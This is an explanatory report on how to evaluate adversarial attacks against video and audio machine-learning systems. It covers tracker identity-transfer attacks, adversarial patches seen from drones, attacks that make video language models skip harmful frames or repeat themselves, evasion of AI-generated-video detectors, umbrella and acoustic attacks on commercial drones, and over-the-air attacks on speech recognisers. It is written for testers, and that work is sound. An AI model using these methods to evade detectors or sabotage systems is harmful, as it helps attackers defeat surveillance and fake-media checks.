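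Trackers usually work in two stages, as *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes. A detector draws boxes around objects in the new frame, while the tracker predicts where each known object should be from its past position and speed. The tracker then pairs predicted boxes with detected ones to minimize the total mismatch, and each detected box takes the identity of the predicted box it is paired with. Some trackers also compare the objects' appearance.

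Other models analyse a whole clip. An action recogniser, for example, may need a second of movement to tell a wave from a punch. Video language models, which answer questions about a video, usually process a sample of its frames.

RAND's claim needs some qualification even for a detector working alone. According to *Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026), detectors of AI-generated still images often fail on video frames, partly because recording and distribution degrade the frames. Testers who use stills should at least take them from compressed video.

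### Staying hidden from frame to frame

A drone that films a lorry for a minute at 25 frames per second captures 1,500 frames of it. An adversarial patch on the lorry's roof has to keep working as the drone circles, the lorry turns and the light changes.

An attack that fails in one frame may be barely affected or ruined, depending on what the system does with a single detection. Trackers are built to cope with gaps in detection, since objects often pass behind trees or each other. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attack on the detector had to succeed at least 98% of the time over 60 consecutive frames to affect the tracker. They knew of no such attack that had done so. RAND similarly estimates that even a patch that works 99% of the time would reveal a vehicle every 3.3 seconds.

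An attack's average success rate may not show whether it is useful. Suppose a patch hides a lorry in 90% of frames. If the failures are evenly spread, the lorry reappears every ten frames and a tracker can easily link the detections. If the patch fails only while the sun glints off the roof, the lorry might be visible for six seconds and then vanish for 54.

Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so failures tend to come in runs, and testers should measure how long those runs last. If every frame were instead an independent trial, a patch that hid the lorry in 90% of frames would have only a 0.2% chance of hiding it for 60 frames in a row, and one that hid it in 98% would have a 30% chance.

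Some systems raise an alarm only when what they detect persists. SINTRA's *Adversarial attack prevention and mitigation report* (2026), from a research project on security at ports, airports and similar sites, describes a fire detector that must find signs of fire in a set number of recent frames, and an abandoned-luggage detector that waits until the owner has been away for long enough. SINTRA argues that such rules force attackers to keep up an attack over many frames instead of altering just one.

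That is true of an attacker who wants to cause a false alarm, but the same rule can help an attacker who wants to hide. If an alarm needs five detections in ten frames, an attacker who reliably suppresses six in every ten will never trigger it. A persistence rule therefore needs testing against both kinds of attacker.

### Scoring a whole track

Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, introduced a score that covers both finding objects and keeping their identities straight. HOTA stands for Higher Order Tracking Accuracy. For a given overlap threshold, it is:

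HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

DetA, the detection accuracy, is TP / (TP + FN + FP), where TP is the number of correct boxes, FN the number of missed objects and FP the number of false boxes, all counted over the whole video. AssA, the association accuracy, is the average of the following figure over all the correct boxes:

A(c) = TPA / (TPA + FNA + FPA)

For a correct box c, TPA counts the correct boxes that show the same object under the same identity number, including c. FNA counts the object's appearances that the tracker missed or gave a different number. FPA counts the boxes where the tracker put that number on something else. The final score is the average over 19 overlap thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95.

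An older score, MOTA (Multi-Object Tracking Accuracy), adds up missed objects, false boxes and identity switches, divides by the number of objects that should have been found across all frames, and subtracts the result from one. An identity switch happens when the tracker gives an object a different ID number from the one it had when the tracker last found it.

Suppose a drone films 100 frames at 25 per second, and every box the detector draws fits perfectly:

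| What happens | Objects found | MOTA | HOTA | Time to first detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lorry gets a new number halfway through | 100% | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0 s |
| Two lorries swap numbers halfway through | 100% | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0 s |
| The tracker misses one lorry in every second frame | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 s |
| The tracker misses one lorry for the first 50 frames | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 s |

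In the first row, DetA is 1 because the detector never misses. But the lorry has each of its two numbers for only 50 of its 100 appearances, so AssA is 0.5 and HOTA is √0.5, or about 0.71. An operator who asked the system to follow lorry 1 has lost it. The second row is worse for the operator, who still sees a lorry labelled 1 but is now following the wrong vehicle, yet neither error lowers MOTA much.

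The last two rows show a limit of HOTA. Both score 0.50, although in one case the lorry had two seconds to get away before it was detected. Time to first detection needs to be measured separately.

HOTA also averages over everything in view. If a tracker gave just one of 50 lorries a new number halfway through, HOTA would still be about 0.995, yet an attacker in that lorry who wanted to shake off a pursuer would have succeeded completely. A tester should report what happened to the attacker's own track as well as the score for the whole scene.

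The part of the score that matters most also depends on the use. Luiten and colleagues suggest that surveillance usually needs a tracker that finds every object, because people can easily ignore extra boxes. For analysing how a crowd moves, keeping the same identity on each person may matter more.

### Confusing a tracker by walking

A frame-by-frame test can miss the attack by Wang and colleagues because every box can be correct in every frame. Without using a patch or changing any pixels, the attacker walks near another person, who is moving normally, and suddenly changes speed, so that the tracker predicts the attacker's position to be close to the other person's. If pairing the identities with the wrong people gives a smaller total mismatch than pairing them correctly, the attacker's identity passes to the other person.

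In a driving simulator, the attack always worked against SORT, a simple tracker whose workings the attacker knew. The same method succeeded up to 93% of the time against five other trackers. These simulated attackers calculated each step as they went, which a person can't do. Volunteers who followed simpler rules in front of a real camera, without seeing the tracker's output, succeeded up to 45% of the time.

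The drop may be larger than it appears from those numbers, because the simulations used a stricter definition of success. They required the two identities to swap and stay swapped, while the real tests required only that one of them move to the wrong person. Trackers also mix up people who pass close together by chance, so a test of this attack needs a control in which nobody is trying to confuse the tracker.

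RAND's claim fails here because an analyst who checked the frames one at a time would find nothing wrong. But RAND was studying an attacker who wanted to hide a vehicle, and a tracker generally makes that harder. In that case, treating the video as separate frames would tend to exaggerate the danger.

Patches can also disrupt trackers. In Armory's simulated street videos, constant patterns badly disrupted a tracker following a single pedestrian, while the weaker of two attacks had much less effect on a tracker following several. The two tests used different measures, so the drops in performance aren't directly comparable.

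### An unknown starting point

When a model classifies whole clips from a live stream, the attacker may know how long each clip is but not which frame it starts on, a problem with no equivalent in still images. Li, Song and colleagues (2018) faced this in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, where they attacked C3D, an action recogniser that takes 16 frames at a time.

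The best change for an attacker to make to a frame depends on the frame's position in the clip. Li and colleagues calculated changes for the same frame when it was fifth in one clip and ninth in another. The correlation between the two changes was only 0.39, where 1 would mean they were identical up to scale. Attacks became less successful as the attacker's clip moved out of alignment with the model's, then more successful again as it approached the start of the model's next clip.

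A live stream also leaves the attacker little time for calculation. At 25 frames per second, the attacker has 40 milliseconds per frame, but a search such as projected gradient descent may need dozens of passes through the model. Li and colleagues therefore prepared a single 16-frame pattern in advance and trained it to work from any starting point when played in a loop. The attacker couldn't know when the relevant action would occur, so the pattern had to run all the time without disrupting the recognition of other actions, because a sudden increase in strange results might alert somebody.

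The looped pattern made C3D misclassify the chosen action more than 80% of the time, while it still recognised most other actions. A simpler version, with the same change in every frame, worked on only some videos. Both attacks required full knowledge of the model and control of the video stream, through an intercepted connection or malware. An attacker with that much access might find it easier to replay old footage.

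The time limit matters less to physical attackers, who usually prepare a patch or costume beforehand. It mainly affects attackers who alter the stream and those who, like the simulated walkers, have to respond to someone else's movements.

A flicker attack slightly changes the colour of each whole frame, by an amount that varies from frame to frame. Armory includes one in its tests of action recognition, and *NetFlick* (2023) uses flicker against neural networks that compress video. A still image can't reproduce the attack, because flicker is a change between frames.

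### Which frames the model sees

An early test of Google's video-labelling tool showed how much the choice of frames matters. According to I-Connect007's *UW Security Researchers Show That Google's AI Tool for Video Searching*, researchers inserted a picture of an Audi into a video once every two seconds, or one frame in 50. A viewer would hardly notice it, but the tool reported with high confidence that the video was about the car.

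Current video language models also skip frames, and different ways of choosing frames produce different weaknesses. In *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025), one attack made a frame selector drop 54% of the harmful frames it would otherwise have kept, but had no effect on another selector. When a system took frames at regular intervals, none of six perturbations changed how often harmful content appeared in the model's output. A test scenario is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the model and how frames are chosen.

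Changing only a video's timing can make a language model repeat itself. *VideoSTF* (2026) tested temporal changes, such as playing a video backwards, with up to 30 tries per video and no access to the models' internals. The attacks succeeded 40% to 83% of the time against VideoLLaMA2 and 28% to 72% against InternVL3.5-8B. Reversal was the weakest method, but it is the clearest counterexample to RAND's claim because it leaves every frame unchanged. Repetitive output is more a nuisance than a way to hide a lorry, although it could make an automated summary useless.

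*VidDoS* (2026) explains that video models also dilute faint noise by skipping frames and averaging information across the rest, so its attack mainly uses a patch. Other attacks try to adapt faint changes to video. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) produces changes that follow the motion in the video and reports a 22.8% average improvement over the next best attack. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) instead tries to break the smooth transition between neighbouring frames in the model's internal representation.

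Most attacks on vision-language models for self-driving cars still alter static images, according to *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026), even though the cars receive continuous video.

### What compression does to an attack

Video compression makes frames depend on one another before they reach any model. A codec, the software that compresses video, stores most frames as changes to an earlier one. It divides the picture into blocks and gives each block a motion vector, which points to the best-matching block in the earlier frame. A small change to one frame can therefore affect how the codec stores the next. The codec also discards fine detail, which may include the attacker's changes.

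*Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) found that changes to pixel values might disappear in compression, while slight distortions of the picture's shape survived. Similarly, in Armory's results for action recognition, compression undid most of the damage from faint changes but almost none from a patterned border.

In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated video, then recompressed the altered clips with H.264, a common codec, at its default quality. Of the attacks that had hidden a fake, 74% still worked against one detector and 84% against another. Shrinking the video to a height of 360 pixels, as a website might, undid more of them. Testers can't assume that compression will remove an attack, and need to use the codec, quality and picture size of the real system.

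Detectors that read motion vectors can look more robust than they are because an attacker can't calculate gradients through the codec. Cakiroglu and colleagues show that, for a typical block, the best match beats the second best by only 0.15 to 0.34 on the 256-level brightness scale. If an attacker may change every pixel by one level, only 5% to 11% of blocks are certain to keep the same motion vector.

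Some of these detectors held up better than others, however. On one general collection of videos, changes of up to two levels cut the share of fakes caught from 78% to 7% for one detector, but only from 96% to 72% for another. The researchers had to search for these changes by trial and error, using the real codec, so a better search might lower detection rates further.

### Detectors of AI-generated video

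A digital attack is realistic here, as it is with altered photographs sent to chatbots, because whoever uploads a video controls its pixels. Cakiroglu and colleagues built a collection of 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real clips of speeches, protests and similar events. They tested attacks that make a fake pass as real and attacks that make real footage look fake. The second kind could help a politician deny a genuine recording.

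They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the real clips. The attacker knew everything about the detector and could change each colour value by up to two levels out of 255, a quarter of the usual limit for still images:

| Detector | Fakes caught, no attack | Fakes caught, under attack | Real clips flagged, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP probe, which judges frames separately | 36% | 0% | 100% |
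| STREAM, which reads the compressed video | 31% | 0% | 100% |
| The best earlier detector built to resist attacks | 39% | 29% | 30% |
| Tau-Anchor, the researchers' own | 78% | 67% | 14% |

The first two detectors were poor even without an attack, but that doesn't explain the collapse under attack. On another collection, STREAM caught 93% of the fakes before the attack and none afterwards. Most detectors were tested on at most ten fakes per video generator, but samples this small are unlikely to explain such large differences.

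An attacker is unlikely to know everything about the detector. But in one example, an attack using only STREAM's scores hid a fake by changing pixels by a single level. The attack could use up to 1,000 queries, so a website that limits uploads and doesn't reveal its scores would be harder to attack.

Cakiroglu and colleagues also found a way to avoid running attacks at every level. A clip keeps its label if its score is further from the threshold than the attack can move it. The distance an attack could move the score grew almost in proportion to the permitted change, so they could use attacks at one level to predict, to within 11 percentage points, the share of clips that would keep their labels at four levels. They checked this on detectors built on a robust image model, and it may not hold elsewhere.

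Reposting a video can defeat detectors even when there is no attacker. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) subjected 10,000 real and AI-manipulated videos to up to 20 rounds of simulated compression like that used by WhatsApp and TikTok. When allowed to flag 1% of real videos by mistake, none of 18 detectors caught more than 15% of the fakes. One detector normally had a 93% chance of scoring a random fake higher than a random real video, but after five rounds of compression that chance fell close to 50%, the same as guessing.

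Someone spreading a fake may therefore need only a few reposts to evade a detector. Testers also need to measure how well a detector handles reposted videos before they blame its failures on an attack. People are not a reliable fallback either. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 225 students and specialists judged 22 clips and were right 54.7% of the time, about what they would have scored by calling every clip fake.

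Models that consider several frames may be somewhat harder to fool. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Fake-Video Detectors Under Adversarial Perturbations* reports that detectors based on single-frame convolutional networks, an older design, failed under every attack. Similar networks that used several frames did slightly better, and transformers, a newer design, did best. Motion estimates were more stable than colour, but lost this advantage when they were calculated from the altered frames, as they would be in a real system. *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) reports that its detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed above 83% under the strongest of four kinds of disturbance, including temporal ones.

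### Too little footage

Anyone can download millions of labelled photographs, but useful drone footage is much harder to get. Armies keep theirs secret, and DARPA ruled out military data for GARD. Flying a drone over the same road in rain, snow and evening light takes time and money. In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026) call field data the gold standard but say it is too expensive to collect for every condition that matters. Their employer, the software company Kitware, offers a tool that alters existing images to imitate such conditions.

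Labelling also makes video tests more expensive. Calculating HOTA requires a correct box and identity for every object in every frame. For ten vehicles filmed for a minute at 25 frames per second, that means 15,000 boxes. The 1,500 frames don't count as independent tests, because they all show the same encounter between a drone and a group of vehicles. Armory's single-pedestrian tracking test has only 20 videos, and those come from a simulator that supplies the labels automatically.

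*Meaningful machine learning robustness evaluation in real-world machine learning enabled system contexts* (Hiett, Boyd and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for the machine-learning parts of a full-motion-video system. A "perturbation engine" first alters images to represent real-world changes, such as different light on the same scene. A pipeline then runs the model on the altered images, and a final stage calculates the scores. The aim is to check that changing conditions won't undermine the system once it is in use.

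The test imitates natural changes, such as evening light, but includes no adversary who chooses changes that hide a lorry. Hiett and colleagues also used a small set of images for what they call a proof of concept, so the results provide little evidence about lost tracks or the timing of clips.

The same pipeline could still be adapted into an adversarial test. The tester would replace the still images with whole video sequences and add an attacker who chooses a pattern or a route before each sequence begins. The natural changes would remain as a control, because a tracker that loses a lorry whenever a cloud passes will also lose one with a patch on its roof, whether or not the patch has any effect.

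## What have tests on drone footage found?

RAND also tried its attacks outdoors. Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep, which stood in for a valuable enemy vehicle, around a remote property with a few buildings, dense foliage and open desert. A professional photographer filmed it from a drone at altitudes of 0 to 400 feet (about 120 metres) and 1,080-pixel resolution. They filmed with and without printed patches. When patches were used, the Jeep carried one or more, and others lay on the ground along its route.

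The researchers ran three detectors of the same design on the footage. One was trained on satellite pictures of many kinds of object, one on overhead pictures of cars, and one on drone footage of a Humvee in a desert. The attacker knew everything about all three, which is the best case for the attacker.

When the researchers added the patches to pictures digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three models. Printed patches were much less effective. They interfered with detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer pick up the pattern. Even at 100 feet, the detectors in RAND's example pictures mistook the Jeep for two objects, which would do little to hide it from an operator.

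RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. A technical paper on the desert tests, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, likewise suggests that the real-world threat "may be overstated".

This is a broad conclusion to draw from one vehicle, one site and one method of designing patches. RAND gives no detection rates for the printed patches and no number of flights, so readers can't tell how sharp the 100-foot limit was. The detectors were also tested outside their training conditions. None had a category for Jeeps, and two were trained on pictures of towns and cities. One of those two often labeled the Jeep a building, although all three detectors located it in most frames when it carried no patch.

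The digital and physical tests also used different scenes. RAND pasted the digital patches into images from the detectors' training datasets, but tested the printed ones in the desert. The patches' drop in performance therefore combines the effects of printing, distance and unfamiliar scenery. Pasting the same patches into the desert footage would have helped to separate these effects. An attacker who knew the terrain could also have designed patches for it, so RAND may have underestimated the threat.

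RAND left decoys out of its study because of limited time and resources and its sponsor's preference. A decoy can lie on the ground and be much larger than a car roof, so the Jeep results are weak evidence about decoys.

### Patch size and altitude

Altitude matters because it affects how many pixels the patch covers. In the notation that Shrestha and colleagues use for their simulated drone pictures:

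pixels across the patch = s / g

Here s is the width of the patch and g is the width of ground that one pixel covers. For a camera pointing straight down, g grows in proportion to altitude.

Suppose a drone films video 1,920 pixels wide with the same 84° field of view as the camera in that simulation. At 100 feet, each pixel covers about 2.9 cm of ground, so a patch one metre wide is about 35 pixels across. At 400 feet, the patch is only about 9 pixels across, but a four-metre vehicle is still about 35 pixels long, so a detector may still find the vehicle when the pattern on its roof is too blurred to make out.

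Zhang and colleagues also considered a surveillance aircraft flying at 25,000 feet, up to 250 km from its target. They estimated that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field, which is too big for a moving vehicle. If the camera stays the same, the necessary width grows in proportion to altitude, so a patch that has to be one metre wide at 100 feet would have to be 250 metres wide at 25,000 feet.

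However, with that camera the vehicle would be smaller than one pixel, and no detector could find it. An aircraft that recognises vehicles from 25,000 feet must have a much longer lens, which enlarges the patch along with the vehicle. The football-field estimate is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker would need. A better test would shrink the vehicle in the picture until the detector could barely recognise it, and check whether the patch still worked. RAND's results suggest that the patch would often fail at that size.

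RAND recommends exploiting this weakness by enlarging or shrinking each picture and running detectors suited to different scales. A patch that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them. The defence is plausible, but an attacker who expected it could use a coarser pattern, such as the blocks of flat colour that Bagley and colleagues tested on person detectors.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

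RAND assumed, without measuring it, that a patch hides the Jeep in 99% of frames. The detector would then find the Jeep in one frame in 100 on average, which RAND estimated as one detection every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. RAND considered this enough for "a clever processing algorithm" to follow the vehicle accurately.

A vehicle moving at 30 miles per hour travels about 45 metres in 3.3 seconds. Software could easily link two detections that far apart on an empty desert road, but in traffic it might link the wrong vehicles.

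A persistence rule changes the result much more. Suppose the system confirms a track only after three detections in a row. If p is the chance of a detection in each frame, and frames are independent, the expected wait is:

1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³ frames

With p = 0.01, this is 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,010,100 frames, or about 9.4 hours at 30 frames per second. The wait is long because the count restarts whenever the patch works, which it does in 99 frames out of 100.

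| Share of frames in which the patch works | Wait for one detection | Wait for two in a row | Wait for three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.3 seconds | 5.6 minutes | 9.4 hours |
| 95% | 0.7 seconds | 14 seconds | 4.7 minutes |
| 90% | 0.3 seconds | 3.7 seconds | 37 seconds |

RAND's argument is strong for a patch that works 90% of the time, since the system would detect the vehicle within about a minute even under the strictest rule in the table. For a 99% patch, the choice of rule matters far more. If the system accepted any three detections, however far apart, the average wait would be only ten seconds.

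All these figures assume that errors are independent, as RAND says in a note, but failures on video tend to occur in consecutive frames. In RAND's experiment, the patches' effect depended heavily on altitude, which hardly changes from one frame to the next.

Suppose instead that the patch fails for one full second in every 100. It still works in 99% of frames, but the vehicle can now stay hidden for 99 seconds at a time, far longer than RAND's 3.3. When the patch fails, the detector finds the vehicle in 30 frames in a row, which is more than enough to confirm a track. Correlating the errors this way lengthens the wait for a single detection but cuts the wait for three in a row from 9.4 hours to less than two minutes. In a more extreme case, the patch might work throughout 99 flights and fail throughout the hundredth.

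Decoys benefit from the same arithmetic. A decoy that fooled the detector in only half of the frames, with each frame independent of the others, would produce three false detections in a row after an average of 14 frames, or about half a second.

### Later tests with real drones

Several more recent papers report tests with real drones. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes printed patches on and around cars. In *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a person wore clothes with an adversarial pattern. The other two attacks target drones that follow a chosen person. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used a printed umbrella to draw the drone closer, and *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used sound to make it follow someone else.

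| Attack | Altitude or distance | What the attacker knew | Flights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches on cars | Altitude about 60 m | Everything about the detector | Number not given; 2,126 frames | Average confidence fell to 21–75% of its usual level |
| Printed clothes | Not given | Everything about one of five detectors | Number not given | Shown only in a chart |
| Umbrella against a DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m from the person at the start | Nothing about the tracker's internals | 10 | Drone came within 9 m in 60% of flights and within 6 m in 30% |
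| Umbrella against a DJI Neo and a HoverAir | About 2 m from the person at the start | Nothing about the trackers' internals | 10 each | Crashed in 60% and 80% of flights |
| Sound | Altitude about 5 m | The camera mount, but not the tracker's internals | 10 | Switched target in 60%; switched or lost it in 80% |

The papers give little information about video resolution in these flights, although it determines how much of a pattern remains visible in the footage. None of the results overturns RAND's conclusion about hiding vehicles from high-flying aircraft. But the umbrella and sound attacks show that adversarial attacks on drones can work at close range against products people can buy.

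The test of car patches is the most similar to RAND's experiment. The patches measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, small enough for a car roof, and still had an effect at an altitude of 60 metres, while RAND's stopped working at about 100 feet (30 metres). This is evidence against treating 100 feet as a general limit.

Lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean the detector missed the car, however. Suppose the detector's usual confidence is 0.9 and it reports anything above 0.5. At 75% of the usual level, confidence would be about 0.68 and the detector would still report the car, but at 21% it would be about 0.19 and the detector would miss it. The frames also amount to only 85 seconds of video, and an average over them can't show how long a car stayed hidden.

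In a digital test, Woo and Lee's optimised roof patch cut the detector's mean average precision from 56% to 6%. A random pattern cut it to 20%, so covering the roof accounted for most of the drop. Strips laid around the car reduced the detector's confidence more than a roof patch in digital tests, but usually less in real footage. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because a roof patch moves with the car, while small changes in position or viewpoint can spoil the effect of strips around it.

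Woo and Lee's physical results may not be new. Their table of these results cites *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, who also put patches on or near real cars and concluded that the threat was "palpable". Both papers may therefore describe the same flights, in which case Woo and Lee's results shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Two teams had reached opposite conclusions in the same year, using different cars, detectors and patches.

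Simulated flights add some support for RAND's findings. Shrestha and colleagues placed patches two metres wide on vehicles seen from 20 to 60 metres up. Against four object detectors, the optimised patches succeeded at most 2.6 percentage points more often than an unoptimised design. Against one model that labels every pixel, however, the advantage was 49 to 60 points, even though the attacker had no access to that model. A patch's failure against one kind of model is therefore weak evidence that another kind is safe.

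Shrestha and colleagues also photographed printed patches on toy cars, from distances scaled to match a drone's view. None of these attacks succeeded, but the test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate that the simulation had predicted. It could rule out only rates above 13.3%.

The test of printed clothes is harder to compare with RAND's because the paper gives no altitude. Yan and colleagues designed the pattern for cameras only 2° to 18° above the horizontal, which capture much more of a shirt than a camera overhead does. They also counted a frame as a success whenever the detector missed the person, even if it would have missed them anyway.

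### Drones that follow people

The umbrella attack exploits the way a drone keeps its distance. Its tracker draws a box around the person, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. If the tracker locks onto a small part of the umbrella's pattern, the box shrinks. The drone responds as if the person had moved away and flies closer, perhaps close enough for someone to catch it with a net gun.

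Xie and colleagues report 100% success at bringing a drone within nine metres when the attacker had full knowledge of the tracker. But in those tests, someone carried the drone towards the umbrella by hand until the tracker's box returned to its original size. Starting distances ranged from six to twelve metres, so some runs met the nine-metre target before the attack began. The results for a stricter target of half a metre are more informative. Two umbrellas designed to keep pulling the drone closer met that target every time, and the others never did.

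The tests on commercial drones used real flights and are more convincing. Only one of the umbrella patterns fooled all three products, and it looked roughly like a standing person. A recording of the DJI Mini 4 Pro controller's screen showed the tracking box shrinking onto the umbrella as the drone approached. But the published success rates don't include flights with a plain umbrella, and ten flights per drone leave a wide margin of error. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

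These results are consistent with RAND's altitude limit, because the drones started at most 12 metres from the umbrella, where the pattern was easy to see. The attackers' aims also differed, since the person with the umbrella wanted the drone to keep following, while RAND's Jeep had to stay hidden from an aircraft whose position its driver couldn't control.

The sound attack uses a frequency that disturbs the motion sensor in the gimbal, the motorised mount that keeps the camera steady. The gimbal then corrects for movement that isn't happening and swings the camera, so the tracker may mistake a second person for its target. The attack doesn't need a visible pattern, so patch size doesn't limit it. The attacker practises on an identical gimbal and plans the signal with a substitute tracker.

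*Banshee* reports an overall success rate of 95.5% in its physical tests, but only 10 of the 110 trials took place in flight. In the other 100, the drone sat on a platform. In simulation, strong wind alone rarely made the trackers switch targets, which suggests that the attack caused the switches. The simulated attack caused far fewer switches between pedestrians at 20 metres than at 10, but it still made the trackers switch between vehicles in 79% of trials at 30 metres.

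For the real flights, Li and colleagues attached a sound-producing device and a motion sensor to the drone. A loudspeaker that didn't touch the drone also worked, but only in the platform tests. An attacker who can get close enough to attach such a device could sabotage the drone in simpler ways, unless the aim is to steal it in flight or escape without its operator noticing.

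## Why is audio hard to test, and what have the tests found?

A doctored recording, like a printed patch, changes on its way to the model. For example, an attacker might play one in an office during a phone call to try to make the transcription software write down a sentence nobody said. This is an over-the-air attack, because the sound travels from a loudspeaker across a room to a microphone.

The loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others. Its sound reaches the phone both directly and by reflecting off the walls, ceiling and furniture, and each reflection arrives later and weaker than the direct sound. Fans, traffic and other voices add noise. The microphone also picks up some frequencies more strongly than others. Automatic gain control then turns loud passages down and quiet ones up, which also raises the noise between words.

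Next, the phone's codec discards detail to save data. A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, so any part of the attack outside that range disappears. The network may drop pieces of the call or deliver them late. A radio link would add static.

*SoK*, a review of attacks on speech systems by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), describes the last stage. A typical recogniser picks out the stretches containing speech and filters out high frequencies. It then cuts what remains into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and summarises the frequencies in each frame. A neural network turns these summaries into probabilities for letters or sounds, and a final step turns these into words.

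*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) warns that an attack that works as a file may fail when played through a loudspeaker, because the equipment, static and background noise degrade the sound. Ordinary speech usually survives this, but an attack may depend on much fainter details.

### Echo as arithmetic

Testers can describe echo more exactly than most of this journey. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, model it as a convolution of the recording with the room impulse response, which is roughly what the microphone would pick up if the loudspeaker made a single sharp click:

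y(n) = sum of h(k) · x(n − k), for k from 0 to M − 1

Here x is the recording as a list of samples, y is the sound at the microphone, h(k) is the strength of the sound that arrives k samples late, and M is the length of the response.

Suppose the recording has two samples, 4 and 2. The direct sound arrives at full strength, and one echo arrives two samples later at half strength, so h is 1, 0, 0.5. The microphone receives 4, 2, 2, 1, where the last two numbers are the echo. In a real room many echoes overlap, so a change the attacker tuned to one syllable arrives mixed with echoes of earlier syllables.

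Some of Armory's tests use a perfect acoustic channel, where h is 1 followed by zeros, so they include no echo.

An attacker can rarely know h in advance, because it depends on the room's size, surfaces and furniture, and on the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. Schönherr and colleagues therefore used expectation over transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle. They simulated random rooms instead of random camera angles, and drew a new room after every ten steps of the search.

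They attacked Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that they knew completely. An attack succeeded only if the transcript matched the attacker's sentence word for word. They made 20 recordings for each version of the attack and played them five times each in a laboratory with adjustable echo. The word error rates below compare the transcript with the attacker's sentence, so a lower figure is better for the attacker:

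| Time for the echo to fade by 60 decibels | Attack built with short simulated echoes | Attack built with long simulated echoes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 5 of 20 worked; 42% word errors | 2 of 20 worked; 33% word errors |
| 0.51 s | 1 of 20; 69% | 2 of 20; 42% |
| 0.65 s | 0 of 20; 92% | 2 of 20; 69% |

The short echoes lasted 512 samples (32 milliseconds at a common rate of 16,000 samples per second), and the long ones lasted 8,192 (about half a second). Simulating longer echoes helped the attack in the most reverberant setting but also made it noisier.

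The attack with long echoes also worked in ordinary rooms, though rarely. With a clear path to the microphone, two of 20 recordings succeeded in a lecture room, one in a meeting room and one in an office. When furniture blocked the path, none succeeded in the lecture room or meeting room. In the office, one still worked when the loudspeaker stood outside the open door. Even these low rates are useful to an attacker who can rehearse, because the attack needs only one recording that works.

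Schönherr and colleagues also concluded that attackers do better without studying the target room, because recordings built for random rooms produced fewer word errors than those built for the target room. Their counts of complete successes don't support this, since six out of 60 recordings of each kind succeeded across speech, music and birdsong.

### Prepared recordings and live speech

Making ten seconds of audio for this attack took about 80 minutes, and roughly four times as long with the longer echoes. Abdullah and colleagues list other attacks that took 4.6, 18 and 32 hours. These delays hardly matter to an attacker who hides a command in an advertisement or a voicemail, but they make these methods unusable in a live conversation. A live speaker can use only changes that need no calculation, such as static, or a noise prepared in advance that works over whatever they say. A test scenario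 should state whether the attacker uses recorded or live speech.

Even a prepared recording has a timing problem, like the unknown starting frame in live video. If a recogniser starts a new frame every ten milliseconds, a recording played aloud may begin at any point within those ten milliseconds. A test that always feeds in the file from its first sample gives the attacker an alignment they couldn't guarantee through a loudspeaker. *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (2020) examines how well two existing attacks tolerate such shifts. Testers can easily check whether an attack tolerates them by adding a random length of silence before each recording.

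### What listeners notice

Some attackers need their audio to sound normal, while others only need it to be intelligible. Most tests measure the change by the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of the original / power of the change)

When the original is 20 decibels louder than the change, it has 100 times the power. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) reports that Carlini and Wagner, whose attack set the pattern for much later work, also measured distortion as relative loudness in decibels.

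The ratio can be low even when a change is harmless. If someone halves the height of every sound wave in a recording, the difference from the original is half as high as the original and has a quarter of its power. The ratio is then only 6 decibels, as low as for speech under heavy static, but a listener would only find the recording quieter. Delaying a recording by a few milliseconds can lower the ratio just as much with no audible difference.

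The signal-to-noise ratio can also make an annoying change look harmless. Loud sounds mask quieter ones that are close to them in pitch and time, an effect that MP3 compression relies on. A faint whine may go unnoticed under a loud vowel but stand out in the pause after it, yet the ratio is the same in both cases. A segmental version calculates the ratio for short stretches and averages the results, which gives more weight to noise in quiet passages, but it still counts noise that nobody can hear.

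Schönherr and colleagues used a model of human hearing to confine most of their changes to places where other sounds would mask them. This made the attack less reliable. In the least reverberant setting, the version built with short echoes fell from five successes to none. The version built with long echoes still succeeded twice, but its word error rate rose from 33% to 70%.

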